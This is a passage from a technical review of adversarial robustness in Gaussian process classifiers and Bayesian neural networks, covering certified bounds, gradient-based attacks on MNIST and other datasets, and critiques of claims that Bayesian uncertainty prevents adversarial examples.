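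The guarantee depends heavily on how an attack is defined, even with the same numbers. The thresholds are 2.13 apart, so if they lie on opposite sides of zero, at least one is within 1.07 of it. The bound allows one feature to move the latent mean by up to 1.88, which is enough to cross zero from that threshold. A guarantee of two features against confident mistakes therefore gives no guarantee against a simple change of class.

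Adding the features one at a time takes far less computation, because it needs one calculation per pixel rather than a separate box for each choice of pixels in an L0 budget. But it assumes that each feature acts where it has the most effect, and those places may be far apart. Slicing along several features at once gives a tighter bound. Smith and colleagues did this for a problem with three features, where the gap was 3.97. They showed that changing two features could raise the latent mean by at most 3.94, so an attacker must change all three to close the gap. The largest increase in a million random trials was 3.49.

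### Why a few inducing points help

The bound gets looser as the number of training points grows, because it adds a separate worst case for each point, so Smith and colleagues replaced the training set with as few as two inducing points. Fewer points also tend to lie further apart, which makes the latent mean less steep. Four points always lie in a three-dimensional flat subspace, so projecting them onto three principal components preserves all the distances between them and keeps the grid search small.

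On the credit data, more inducing points brought little accuracy and weakened the guarantee:

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Gap between thresholds | Largest effect of one feature (bound) | Features the attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.22 | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 | 1 |

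A guarantee that an attacker must change at least one feature offers no protection. To see whether the classifier or the method was responsible for such a weak guarantee, Smith and colleagues tested five million pairs of inputs that differed in one, two or three features. With four or more inducing points, the tests found confident mistakes with exactly as many changes as the bound allowed, so these larger models really were vulnerable. With two inducing points, the tests found confident mistakes only after three changes, one more than the bound.

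The pattern did not hold on a harder task, separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, where the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the largest number they tried. They suggest this is partly because the points are placed to maximise the model's fit, without regard to robustness.

### Results on digits, credit, banknotes and spam

The strongest guarantees were for classifiers trained on 1,000 full-size MNIST images of 0s and 1s, with four inducing points. They used 475 of the 784 pixels because the rest hardly varied.

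| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Gap between thresholds | Pixels the attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.154 | 90.5% | 12.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.9 | 76 |
| 21.544 | 100% | 3.5 | 44 |
| 46.416 | 99.0% | 2.5 | 58 |

A longer lengthscale shrinks the gap, but it also shrinks the effect of each pixel. The most influential pixels could each change the latent mean by about 0.85 on average at a lengthscale of 2.154, and by about 0.065 at a lengthscale of 10. The best lengthscale for robustness was also one of the two most accurate.

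The guarantees were much smaller on the other tasks. For 3s and 5s reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, a GPC with a lengthscale of 2 had a guarantee of three pixels and more than 80% accuracy, compared with two pixels and about 70% for logistic regression. With 100 training points and suitable lengthscales, the GPC had a guarantee of three of 14 features for credit applications and two of four for forged banknotes, while logistic regression had a guarantee of one feature on both. Neither model had a guarantee on spam, although both were more than 85% accurate. A failed bound doesn't prove that an attack exists, but Smith and colleagues suspect that some data make protection difficult.

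They also measured how close the bound is to what a real attack achieves. An attack in the style of GPJM often failed because it moved the image away from the training data. Their version also picks the pixel with the largest gradient, but then searches that pixel's range for the value that changes the latent mean most. They ran it on 470 confidently classified 0s and 1s, using a GPC with a lengthscale of 4 and a kernel variance of 202, both chosen by maximum likelihood. For some images, changing five pixels was enough. The adversarial bound for this model was three, so the true minimum is between three and five.

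The 76-pixel figure depends on the kernel settings. With settings chosen for fit, the same pair of digits gave a classifier that an attacker could confidently fool by changing five pixels. A defender who wants a large guarantee has to choose the model with that in mind, and Smith and colleagues propose computing the bound during model selection.

The guarantee also depends on the kernel. The exponential kernel, exp(−r/ℓ) at distance r, does not split into a product over features, so they enclosed it between weighted sums of seven RBF kernels. On small digit images with 35 pixels, one pixel could then change the latent mean by up to 5.74, which exceeds the gap of 3.18. With the RBF kernel, one pixel could change it by up to 1.88 and the gap was 2.44, so at least two pixels must change to cross the gap. They attribute the difference partly to the approximation but mainly to the exponential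 kernel's rougher latent mean.

### The L0 norm and the missing variance

Patanè and colleagues object that the method handles only L0 attacks and two classes, and that it ignores the latent variance.

The restriction to L0 is a serious limitation for images. A guarantee that covers changes to 76 pixels does not protect against an attacker who changes all 475 by a small amount, as GPFGS does. It also offers limited protection against the stickers that motivated the choice of norm, since a 9 × 9 patch contains 81 pixels and covers only a tenth of the image. Smith and colleagues think that limiting how far each feature can move would give a loose bound for the L1 norm, but they leave this for later work.

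Their reply about the variance is more convincing. Variance pulls the class probability towards one half, so it can only make a confident mistake harder to produce. Ignoring it loosens the bound but leaves it valid. This argument is sound for attacks that change the predicted class, but they apply it to changes in probability generally. That is too broad, because a fall in variance alone can raise a probability that is already above one half.

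They also doubt that the variance would tighten the bound much, because under an RBF kernel the latent mean is usually close to zero wherever the variance is high. The HCLU experiments support this, at least for L2 attacks, where requiring low variance in addition to high confidence hardly increased the size of the changes. Leaving out the variance also lets the method work for any classifier whose score is a weighted sum of RBF kernels.

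### Functions drawn from the posterior

The class probability can be stable while many individual latent functions are not. In the two-point model, the latent mean is positive throughout T = [0.5, 1.5], which certifies class +1. Yet at x = 0.5 alone, where the mean is 0.58 and the variance is 0.25, 12% of the functions are negative.

Looking at each input separately understates the problem. Cardelli and colleagues give an example with ten inputs and a random function that is safe at each one with probability 0.85. If its values are independent, it is safe at all ten with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. They therefore study the probability that a single function, drawn from the posterior, falls by more than δ somewhere in T:

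P( f(x₀) − f(x) > δ for some x in T ) ≤ exp(−η² / 2ξ)

Here ξ is the largest variance of the difference f(x₀) − f(x) over T. The quantity η is what remains of δ after two subtractions, and it must be positive:

η = δ − (largest drop in the latent mean within T) − E

E is an upper bound on how far the function, with its mean subtracted, is expected to fall within T.

The inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that the function changes from its original value. Both the paper's list of contributions and a later summary by Patanè and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the function stays close to that value, which would not guarantee robustness.

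Two results about Gaussian processes supply the proof. The Borell–TIS inequality states that the maximum of a zero-mean GP rarely exceeds its own expected value by much: the probability of exceeding it by η is at most exp(−η²/2ξ). (The paper's appendix omits the minus sign.) The expected maximum is usually unknown, so Cardelli and colleagues bound it with Dudley's entropy integral. When T is a cube with p features and sides of length D,

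E = 12 ∫ √( p · ln(1 + √p·K·D/z) ) dz, for z from 0 to half of d_max

K limits how fast the function can vary. The standard deviation of the difference between its values at two inputs is at most K times the distance between them. For an RBF kernel, K = s/ℓ satisfies this bound. The quantity d_max is the largest such standard deviation for any two inputs in T. The logarithm comes from the number of small balls needed to cover T, since a function has more chances to reach an extreme value in a region that needs many balls. The bounds on the latent mean and variance come from linear enclosures of the kernel.

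The theorem is general, but its bound is loose. For the two-point model with x₀ = 1 and T = [0.5, 1.5], the integral gives E = 7.1, and the latent mean drops by 0.32. The theorem therefore gives no information unless δ exceeds 7.4, more than seven times the prior standard deviation. Nearly all the looseness comes from the integral, because the actual expected maximum is about 0.4, and using that value for E would bound the probability of a drop of more than 2 by about 0.02. E shrinks in proportion to the width of T, falling to about 0.1 when T is 0.012 wide. In the worst case, it also grows in proportion to the number of features.

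### Experiments with sampled functions

Cardelli and colleagues tested the bound on a regression problem with two features and 128 training points. They compared a small square around the origin, where the latent mean is nearly flat, with one around (3, 3), where the mean changes quickly and the variance is high. As a check, they drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each at 2,025 points in the square. This underestimates the true probability because it misses violations that occur only between those points. The bound was tighter at the origin than at (3, 3).

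They then trained GPs on MNIST with a kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide neural network, treating the labels as measurements. They used SIFT, a method for finding distinctive image regions, to select 14 patches from three test images, and let an attacker change every pixel in one patch by up to 0.05 or 0.15. Raising the limit to 0.15 nearly doubled the bound for some patches and hardly changed it for others. The patches that SIFT ranked as most prominent were not consistently the least robust.

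Cardelli and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to rejecting uncertain inputs. For one patch in each of three images, they computed the highest variance an attacker could reach and divided it by the variance of the original. The ratio rose steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, so more data made altered images stand out more. It fell quickly to a plateau as the number of layers in the corresponding network rose from one to ten. They conclude that variance thresholds become less effective with more complex architectures. The sample is small, and the measure makes the defence look better than it is, because it uses the highest-variance image in the region, while an adaptive attacker would look for the lowest-variance one.

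Patanè and colleagues point out that the theorem is also limited as a guarantee for a GPC, because it describes the latent function rather than the classifier's decision and because the true posterior of a GPC is not Gaussian. In *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) address classification directly by bounding the probability that an adversarial example succeeds. Their bound depends on the size of the perturbation, the kernel, and the distance between the two closest training points with different labels. It needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. Their experiment on ImageNet agreed with the bound, and changing the kernel's parameters changed the bound.

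### The same question for Bayesian neural networks

In a Bayesian neural network, each draw of the weights gives one function. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines probabilistic safety as the probability that a network drawn this way maps every input in T to an output in a chosen safe set S. For a classifier, S can be the set of outputs that favour the original class. The tools for GPs do not apply, because the outputs of a Bayesian network are not Gaussian even when its weights are. Replacing the network with a GP would give a guarantee only for the GP.

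Wicker and colleagues instead search the space of weights:

1. Draw a set of weights and put a box around it, so that each weight can vary within an interval.
2. Bound the network's output for all inputs in T and all weights in the box at once, using intervals or pairs of linear functions.
3. Keep the box if every possible output lies in S.
4. Repeat, merge boxes that overlap, and add up the probability that the weights fall in the boxes.

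The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of safety because it includes no unsafe networks but may leave out safe ones outside the boxes.

On an aircraft collision-avoidance task with four input variables and a network of 512 hidden units, the method proved that each of four safety properties holds with probability at least 0.97. Linear functions gave slightly tighter bounds than intervals but took about five times as long to compute.

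On MNIST, more than half of 100 test images had a guaranteed safety above 0.9, for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The attacker's L∞ budget was only 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level if pixels run from 0 to 1. The budget was this small partly because the network has about 269,000 weights. A single box that contains 90% of the probability must extend about five standard deviations in either direction for each weight. The output bounds must allow for all these variations together, which leaves little room for changes to the image. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reports provably tighter lower bounds than earlier sampling-based methods, with tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

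A defender who needs to know whether one prediction can change should use a certificate at the test point. The adversarial bound is suited to choosing a model before deployment, and the probability bounds are suited to systems that act on individual sampled functions.

| Guarantee | What is fixed | What varies | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate at a test point | The trained model, the test input and T | The input within T | Any norm, with boxes (L∞) the easiest |
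| Adversarial bound | The latent mean and the two confidence thresholds | The starting input, the choice of features and their new values | L0 |
| Bound over sampled functions | The posterior, the test input and T | The input within T and the function drawn from the posterior | L∞ in the main results, other shapes with looser or more complicated bounds |

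## What certified ranges show about attacks and training

Researchers can use branch and bound to check how close an attack comes to the worst case and to compare GPCs trained in different ways. Blaas and colleagues did both in 2020, and Patanè and colleagues later extended the experiments with more data, a second attack and sparse models.

### Datasets and perturbation regions

Patanè and colleagues trained each two-class GPC on about 1,000 points. They used an RBF kernel and chose its settings by maximising the marginal likelihood.

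| Dataset | Classes | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Two clusters in the plane | 2 | 98% |
| Spam | Spam and ordinary email | 11 | 93% |
| MNIST | 3s and 8s | 196 | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirts and shirts | 196 | 90% |

The researchers cut the spam data from 57 features to 11 by repeatedly training a logistic regression and dropping the least useful features until accuracy began to fall. The remaining features include the frequency of the word "free" and the number of capital letters. They also shrank the images from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 pixels, which left fewer kernel settings to estimate.

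The attacker may change each permitted feature by up to γ, so T is a box. The attacker may change every feature in the synthetic and spam data, but only a few pixels that SIFT picks out as distinctive in the images, which keeps the search manageable.

### Adversarial examples that the attacks missed

The first experiment compared the certified range with the result of GPFGS at increasing values of γ. GPFGS takes a single signed step along the gradient of the latent mean. The table combines the test points from both versions of the study.

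| Test point | Features the attacker may change | Result of GPFGS |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic point | 2 | Missed the adversarial examples |
| Spam email | 11 | Found an adversarial example |
| Handwritten 8 | 10 pixels | Missed the adversarial examples |
| Handwritten 3 | 3 pixels | Missed the adversarial examples |
| Shirt | 10 pixels | Understated the worst case |

Branch and bound found adversarial examples for every one of these inputs. On the two digits, GPFGS found none even at γ = 1, where the attacker may set the chosen pixels to any value. Anyone relying on GPFGS alone would have concluded that no change to those pixels could alter the class.

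Blaas and colleagues attribute the failure on the synthetic point to a gradient that points away from the decision boundary, as it does at x = 1.5 in the two-point model. The spam model is almost linear around the chosen email, so a single step works well there.

The gradient was also misleading in another experiment, where Blaas and colleagues averaged each feature's effect over 50 test points. They used LIME, which explains a classifier by fitting a linear model around each input, and it got the direction of both effects wrong. Their own measure, which compares the prediction ranges on either side of an input, was also wrong for small changes and became right only at γ = 2. Since the ranges are accurate, the error must come from the local slope of the class probability.

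This problem may be unusually easy to find in the synthetic model. The cluster centres are about seven standard deviations apart, so the best possible classifier would label more than 99.9% of points correctly. The model's accuracy was only 98%, which suggests that its kernel settings suited the data poorly.

Patanè and colleagues also tested a stronger attack, a version of Carlini and Wagner's for the L∞ norm. It generally came closer to the worst case than GPFGS for large γ, but it still understated the worst case on the spam email and did worse than GPFGS on the synthetic point for small γ. Neither attack was reliably better, so even the more harmful of the two results would give only a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do.

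These comparisons prove that the attacks can miss adversarial examples, but estimating how often would require running them on a random sample of inputs instead of five selected ones. Stronger attacks were also feasible for such small regions. An attacker could try every combination of lowest and highest pixel values, which is 1,024 combinations for ten pixels and eight for three. GPFGS tries one combination for each γ. An attack with random restarts would have been a fairer test of what attacks in general can find.

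### Using the ranges to choose pixels

The ranges can also guide an attack. Patanè and colleagues trained three-class models on images of the digits 3, 5 and 8 and on images of t-shirts, shirts and pullovers. For each of six images, they ranked the pixels by how far a change to each one could move the class probabilities, then changed the pixels in that order until the predicted class changed. When they ranked the pixels with LIME instead, the attack needed more pixels, in some cases more than three times as many, which made the images look more robust.

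The successful changes to digits made some sense to a person. For example, the upper half of an altered 3 looked like an 8. In the clothing images, changing pixels near the border was enough for an attack to succeed, although these pixels have little to do with what the garment is.

### EP, Laplace and longer training

For the second experiment, Patanè and colleagues measured robustness by the width of the certified range:

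δ = (upper bound on the largest class probability in T) − (lower bound on the smallest)

A small δ means that no permitted change moves the probability far. Values of δ were computed for 50 random test points per dataset with γ = 0.1, and models that used the Laplace approximation were compared with models that used EP.

EP gave smaller values of δ on all four datasets, with the smallest difference on spam. On the synthetic data and MNIST, they describe the EP models as about five times more robust. δ also fell as they increased the number of steps, or epochs, in the search for kernel settings from 10 to 40 to 100. The same trend appeared in a regression model that predicts 14 measures of water quality from 16 inputs, where δ is the largest change in the predicted values.

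They conclude that a GP becomes more robust as its posterior becomes more accurate, and they cite theoretical work on Bayesian neural networks in support. EP is the more accurate approximation, and Kuss and Rasmussen found it surprisingly close to a careful sampling method in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*.

Blaas and colleagues also checked the accuracy of each approximation on their own data. They compared it with the posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method whose result they treated as correct.

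| Dataset | Distance from Laplace | Distance from EP | Robustness advantage of EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 | About 5 times |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 | Smallest of the three |
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.32 | About 5 times |

The spam result fits their explanation, because the two approximations were almost equally accurate and almost equally robust there. The other two results fit less well, because Laplace's error was more than seven times EP's on the synthetic data and only 1.6 times EP's on MNIST, but the advantage in robustness was about the same on both. Three datasets are also too few to establish a correlation.

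### How confidence affects δ

The main weakness of the argument is its use of δ as the measure. A classifier that gives every input a probability of one half has δ = 0 but is useless. Extreme confidence also makes δ small, because the link function is nearly flat when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

The two-point model shows the size of this effect. Changing λ, the steepness of the probit link, changes the confidence but not the latent function. The table is for x₀ = 1 and γ = 0.1.

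| λ | Probability of class +1 at x₀ | Range over T | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.536 | 0.534 to 0.537 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.794 to 0.809 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.996 to 0.998 | 0.002 |

The decision boundary is at x = 0 in every row, so the attacker always has to move the input by 1 to change the class. But δ varies by a factor of about seven, which is more than it differs between EP and Laplace.

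Laplace makes a GPC underconfident, so its probabilities tend to stay near the middle of the scale, where a change in the latent mean has the most effect. EP gives more confident predictions, which lie closer to the end of the scale, where the link function is flatter. Part of EP's advantage could therefore come from this greater confidence rather than from adversarial examples being further away. Patanè and colleagues do not report the models' confidence alongside δ, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. One figure from the 2020 experiments suggests that Laplace models could have very low confidence. A three-class model gave a handwritten 3 a probability of only 0.58, which fell to 0.40 when Blaas and colleagues whitened a patch of pixels.

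Confidence may not explain the whole difference either. Suppose the two-point model has a probit likelihood and a prior variance of 100. With the kernel settings fixed, switching from Laplace to EP raises the probability of class +1 at x = 1 from 0.73 to 0.90, but δ stays at about 0.0135 because the steeper latent mean under EP cancels the benefit of the flatter link.

The kernel settings are another possible cause. Laplace and EP give different estimates of the marginal likelihood, so maximising these estimates can lead to different lengthscales and prior variances. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that some approximations predict well even though their estimates of the marginal likelihood are poor, so the posterior and the settings can differ in quality. Holding the settings fixed while changing the approximation would isolate the effect of the posterior.

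The effect of longer training is similarly ambiguous. More epochs change only the kernel settings. If training ends with longer lengthscales, the latent mean becomes flatter and δ falls, whether or not the posterior has become more accurate. The link function can't be the only explanation, because the trend also appears in the water-quality model, which is a regression model and has no link function. But a regression model that always predicts the average has δ = 0, so the trend still doesn't show that useful predictions became more robust. Blaas and colleagues contrast the trend with deep learning, where more training can reduce robustness. The comparison is loose, because an epoch in a neural network adjusts the weights that fit the labels, while here it adjusts a few kernel settings.

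On the synthetic data, δ has little to do with adversarial examples, because with γ = 0.1 in standardised units, fewer than one point in a thousand lies close enough to the best possible boundary for an attacker to move it across. The error tolerance may also matter on MNIST, where δ was small because the attacker could change so few pixels. A tolerance of 0.01 at each end of the range means δ can exceed the true width by up to 0.02.

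A better measure for two classes would be the smallest γ at which an adversarial example exists. It depends only on the sign of the latent mean, so changing the confidence alone cannot improve it. The method can already compute this measure, as the plots for individual test points show. Until someone compares EP and Laplace on it, the claim that accurate posteriors make GPCs harder to attack remains a plausible hypothesis.

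### Sparse models and more training data

Patanè and colleagues also measured δ for sparse models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with γ = 0.15. They used EP throughout, with 250 to 7,500 training images and 100 to 500 inducing points that they picked at random from those images. They compared three approximations:

- FIC (fully independent conditional) keeps the correct prior variance at each training input.
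- DTC (deterministic training conditional) treats the latent values at the training inputs as if the inducing points determined them exactly.
- VAR (the variational method) uses a similar approximation to DTC but penalises settings for which the inducing points represent the training data badly.

More training images generally made the FIC and VAR models more robust. Beyond 2,500 images, the VAR calculations became unstable, and the extra noise needed to stabilise them made δ larger again. With DTC, more images made the MNIST model slightly less robust and left the Fashion-MNIST model about the same. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and 6 on Fashion-MNIST.

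DTC generally became more accurate with more data but not more robust, which is evidence against a simple link between better models and robustness. The same doubt about confidence applies to the FIC and VAR results as to the comparison of EP with Laplace.

The number of inducing points had little effect on δ, whereas Smith and colleagues' guarantee for credit data weakened as they added inducing points. Their guarantee covers every starting input and changes of any permitted size, while δ describes small changes around individual test points. A model can be flat around most of its test data and still be steep elsewhere.

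### Ten pixels out of 196

The image results cover very little of each image. Ten of 196 pixels is about 5%, and in the 2020 comparison of EP with Laplace, Blaas and colleagues used only the most influential SIFT feature of each digit. A certificate for ten pixels does not apply if an attacker changes any other pixel.

The running times explain the restriction. Blaas and colleagues timed the search for the largest class probability on 50 MNIST digits, using a laptop and a tolerance of 0.025. With γ = 0.25, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once the attacker could change more than seven pixels. With γ = 0.125, ten pixels took only a few seconds. Running time therefore depends on the size of the change as well as the number of pixels. Certifying very small changes to a whole image might be possible if the first bound is tight enough to make splitting unnecessary.

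The spam experiment is more complete because it covers every feature the classifier uses, but its box only approximates what a spammer can do. The box lets all 11 features vary independently by a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas adding a word to a real email changes several word frequencies at once.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a larger version of these experiments. The Matlab code is public under the name *check GPclass* and includes examples for the synthetic, spam and MNIST data. Other researchers could therefore use it to rerun the comparison of EP with Laplace and record each model's confidence as well as δ.

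## Whether Bayesian uncertainty protects in principle

Patanè and colleagues suggested that GPCs become harder to attack as their posteriors become more accurate. If so, exact Bayesian inference might prevent adversarial examples altogether. Most arguments for and against this idea concern Bayesian neural networks, but they are also relevant to GPs because a Bayesian neural network with Gaussian priors on its weights approaches a GP as its layers grow wider.

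### Two sufficient conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a classifier cannot have adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

1. The model has the same symmetries as the data. If a small shift never changes the class of a digit, it must not change the model's prediction either.
2. The model is uncertain everywhere except near its training inputs and the copies of them that those symmetries produce.

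They count only confident mistakes as adversarial. They measure uncertainty by the mutual information between the weights and the label, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction (the predictive entropy) minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It is high when networks drawn from the posterior are each confident but disagree, and low when they agree or are all equally unsure. The mutual information never exceeds the predictive entropy.

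The proof assumes that the model gives every training label a probability of 1. A two-class prediction counts as confident if one class has a probability above 1 − ε. Because the prediction changes continuously with the input, each training input has a ball around it in which the model stays confident of that input's label. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires the mutual information to exceed the entropy of a prediction with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. The predictive entropy is at least as large as the mutual information, so both classes have probabilities between ε and 1 − ε. Every input therefore either lies near a training input and gets its label, or gets an unconfident prediction.

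The first condition makes the model useful rather than safe. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two classes that form concentric spheres. A model with rotational symmetry can classify every point on both spheres from just one training point on each. Without that symmetry, its predictions would be highly uncertain nearly everywhere except at its training points.

As Gal and Smith acknowledge, the theorem does not show that any such model exists. It also assumes, without saying so, that all the inputs in a ball belong to the same class. The size of each ball depends on how quickly the model's prediction changes, not on where the true class changes. If a ball contains inputs from the other class, the model is confidently wrong on them. The second condition is also close to the conclusion, since it already assumes that the model is never confident far from its training data.

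### Which condition an RBF kernel meets

Gal and Smith name the GP with an RBF kernel as a model whose uncertainty rises away from the data, and warn that with other kernels uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all. The two-point model behaves as they describe. Its confidence in class +1 reaches 0.75 only between x = 0.68 and x = 1.67, and its confidence in class −1 reaches 0.75 only in the mirror-image interval.

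The two-point model does not meet the formal condition. A threshold of 0.75 requires more than 0.81 bits of mutual information outside those two intervals, but the model has only 0.15 bits at x = 0 and 0.28 bits far from the data, because the sampled functions do not differ enough with a prior variance of 1. A prior variance of 100 would raise the value far from the data to about 0.9 bits. However, the proof needs only high predictive entropy, which the two-point model has.

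On images, an RBF kernel fails the first condition because it can assign low similarity to two images that differ only by a slightly shifted stroke. In principle this should only reduce coverage, because the GPC would reject shifted digits instead of misclassifying them. In practice, modellers choose a lengthscale long enough for the GPC to classify new images, and the GPC then also confidently misclassifies some altered images. The HCLU attack found such images for which the GPC's variance was low.

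A modeller can build known symmetries into the kernel. A hybrid model can learn symmetries from data, but feature collapse may then make it confident on unfamiliar inputs, which would violate the second condition.

### Near-exact inference on synthetic digits

To test the theory, Gal and Smith needed data whose true distribution they knew. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that in this case compressed each MNIST digit to two numbers and reconstructed the image from them. They then placed small Gaussian bumps at the positions of the 0s, 1s and 4s, drew 5,000 points from them, and decoded the points into images. This let them estimate how probable any image was.

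Attacks on an ordinary network moved images into less probable regions. A Bayesian network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) had higher mutual information in such regions, as the theory requires. Gal and Smith then attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, which accumulates gradients over several steps. The table gives the share of labels that changed.

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Under attack | Under random noise |
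|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bayesian | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | Bayesian | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

The Bayesian network resisted the attack far better than the ordinary network, although random noise changed its labels more often. At an attack strength of 0.2, the ordinary network was confidently wrong, with an average predictive entropy of 0.03 on attacked images, compared with 0.59 for the Bayesian network.

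However, the attack may have been weak. It computed each gradient from one network newly drawn from the posterior, so every step followed the slope of a single random network rather than that of the averaged prediction. It also was not designed to keep the uncertainty low.

### Gradients that cancel out

A different theoretical argument concerns the attacker's gradient. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, start from the common assumption that real images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Their argument has three steps:

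1. With unlimited width and unlimited data, a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss has no slope along the manifold, so any gradient must point straight off it.
2. The data do not determine what the network does off the manifold. For any network whose loss slopes one way at an input, another network fits the data equally well and slopes the opposite way.
3. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, their gradients cancel in the average.

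FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, even though an attacker could easily fool each individual network.

The result requires unlimited width and data, training to zero loss, a smooth manifold, an uninformative prior on the weights, and an average over the exact posterior. Zero loss also rules out ambiguous inputs, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

The third step is the weakest, because an opposite network can exist without having equal posterior weight. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, describes the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. It proves the cancellation for GPs, and from there for infinitely wide networks, under the stronger assumption that the manifold is a flat subspace.

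### The same result for a GP

The GP theorem holds for any number of training points. If the training inputs and the attacked input all lie in a flat subspace, the gradient of the latent mean has no component perpendicular to that subspace. For the RBF kernel, the gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors xᵢ − x, which all lie in the subspace, so the gradient does too. Bortolussi and colleagues prove the same result for other kernels that depend on distances or dot products, in both regression and classification. The gradient of the variance, which the HCLU attack also uses, has the same form, so it has no perpendicular component either.

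With an RBF kernel, moving a test point a distance h perpendicular to the subspace containing the training data multiplies its kernel value with every training point by exp(−h²/2ℓ²). The latent mean shrinks by the same factor but keeps its sign, so in a two-class GPC the predicted class does not change. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, turning it white does not help an attacker change the label.

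This protection does not extend to changes within the subspace. In one regression experiment, Bortolussi and colleagues placed the data on a line in the plane and measured the average gradient of each model's prediction. For an HMC network with 512 hidden units, the gradient was 0.013 perpendicular to the line and 1.20 along it. For an ordinary network of the same size, the figures were 0.123 and 1.53. Bayesian averaging therefore reduced the perpendicular gradient by about 90%, but the gradient along the line by only about 20%.

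Real images do not lie in a flat subspace either. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on a curved manifold if only nearby training points influence the prediction, because a small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat.

### A zero gradient is not a certificate

A zero gradient means the loss is flat at one input. It gives no information about the class a short distance away. In the two-point model, an attacker who starts at the peak of the latent mean, x = 1.20, computes a gradient of zero, yet every negative x is in class −1.

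Carbone and colleagues note that even a tiny gradient can be enough for FGSM if the signs of its components remain meaningful. Their theorem also applies only to inputs on the manifold, so it does not cover an attacker who adds random noise before computing the first gradient.

Carbone and colleagues' own experiments show that an attack can fail even when the model is not robust. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, an HMC network classified 97% of 500 MNIST images correctly under PGD and 96% under FGSM, but only 85% when each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random. They take this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. It also means that at least 15% of the images could be misclassified within the budget, and that PGD missed most of these cases.

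Bortolussi and colleagues later reported less extreme results. On MNIST with the same budget, PGD failed on 86% of images for an HMC network and on 33% for an ordinary one. They also found the Bayesian networks more robust to ZOO, an attack that does not need access to the gradient. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the model's predictions, so a flat prediction would hinder it as well.

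### Corrected attacks on the labels

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind these robustness results and found three problems:

- The attack applied the softmax function twice, which made the class probabilities more even and weakened the gradient.
- It averaged the gradients of the individual networks, when it should have taken the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction.
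- Very large network outputs caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.

After fixing these problems, Feng and colleagues used PGD to reduce an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST from 95.9% to 2.2%. The drop is partly due to a larger attack budget, since they allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and Carbone and colleagues had reported results for 0.1. They accept the theory for infinitely wide networks but argue that it does not explain the robustness reported for finite ones.

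Their comparison of newly trained networks is more informative because it uses the same attack and budget for Bayesian and ordinary models. The table gives accuracy for a small convolutional network, with an attack budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | Training | Unmodified | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
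| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

The Bayesian networks were no harder to fool, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller budgets either. Three approximations to the posterior that need less computation also failed under PGD. Any gradient cancellation in these networks left enough gradient for an ordinary attack to work.

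### Attacks on uncertainty-based detection

A Bayesian network could still be useful if it were uncertain about its mistakes. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) tested four types of Bayesian network on MNIST. FGSM quickly lowered their accuracy, but mutual information and predictive entropy rose with the strength of the attack, much as they did under random noise. Rawat and colleagues concluded that uncertainty could help detect adversarial examples. They tried only single-step attacks, none of which aimed to keep uncertainty low.

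In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) used an autoencoder to turn points on a two-dimensional map into images, then measured a dropout network's uncertainty about each image using mutual information. In some regions of the map far from any real digit, the network confidently classified meaningless shapes. They think that dropout represents only one of the posterior's many peaks and so misses much of the disagreement between plausible networks. Combining several dropout networks raised the uncertainty in some of these regions.

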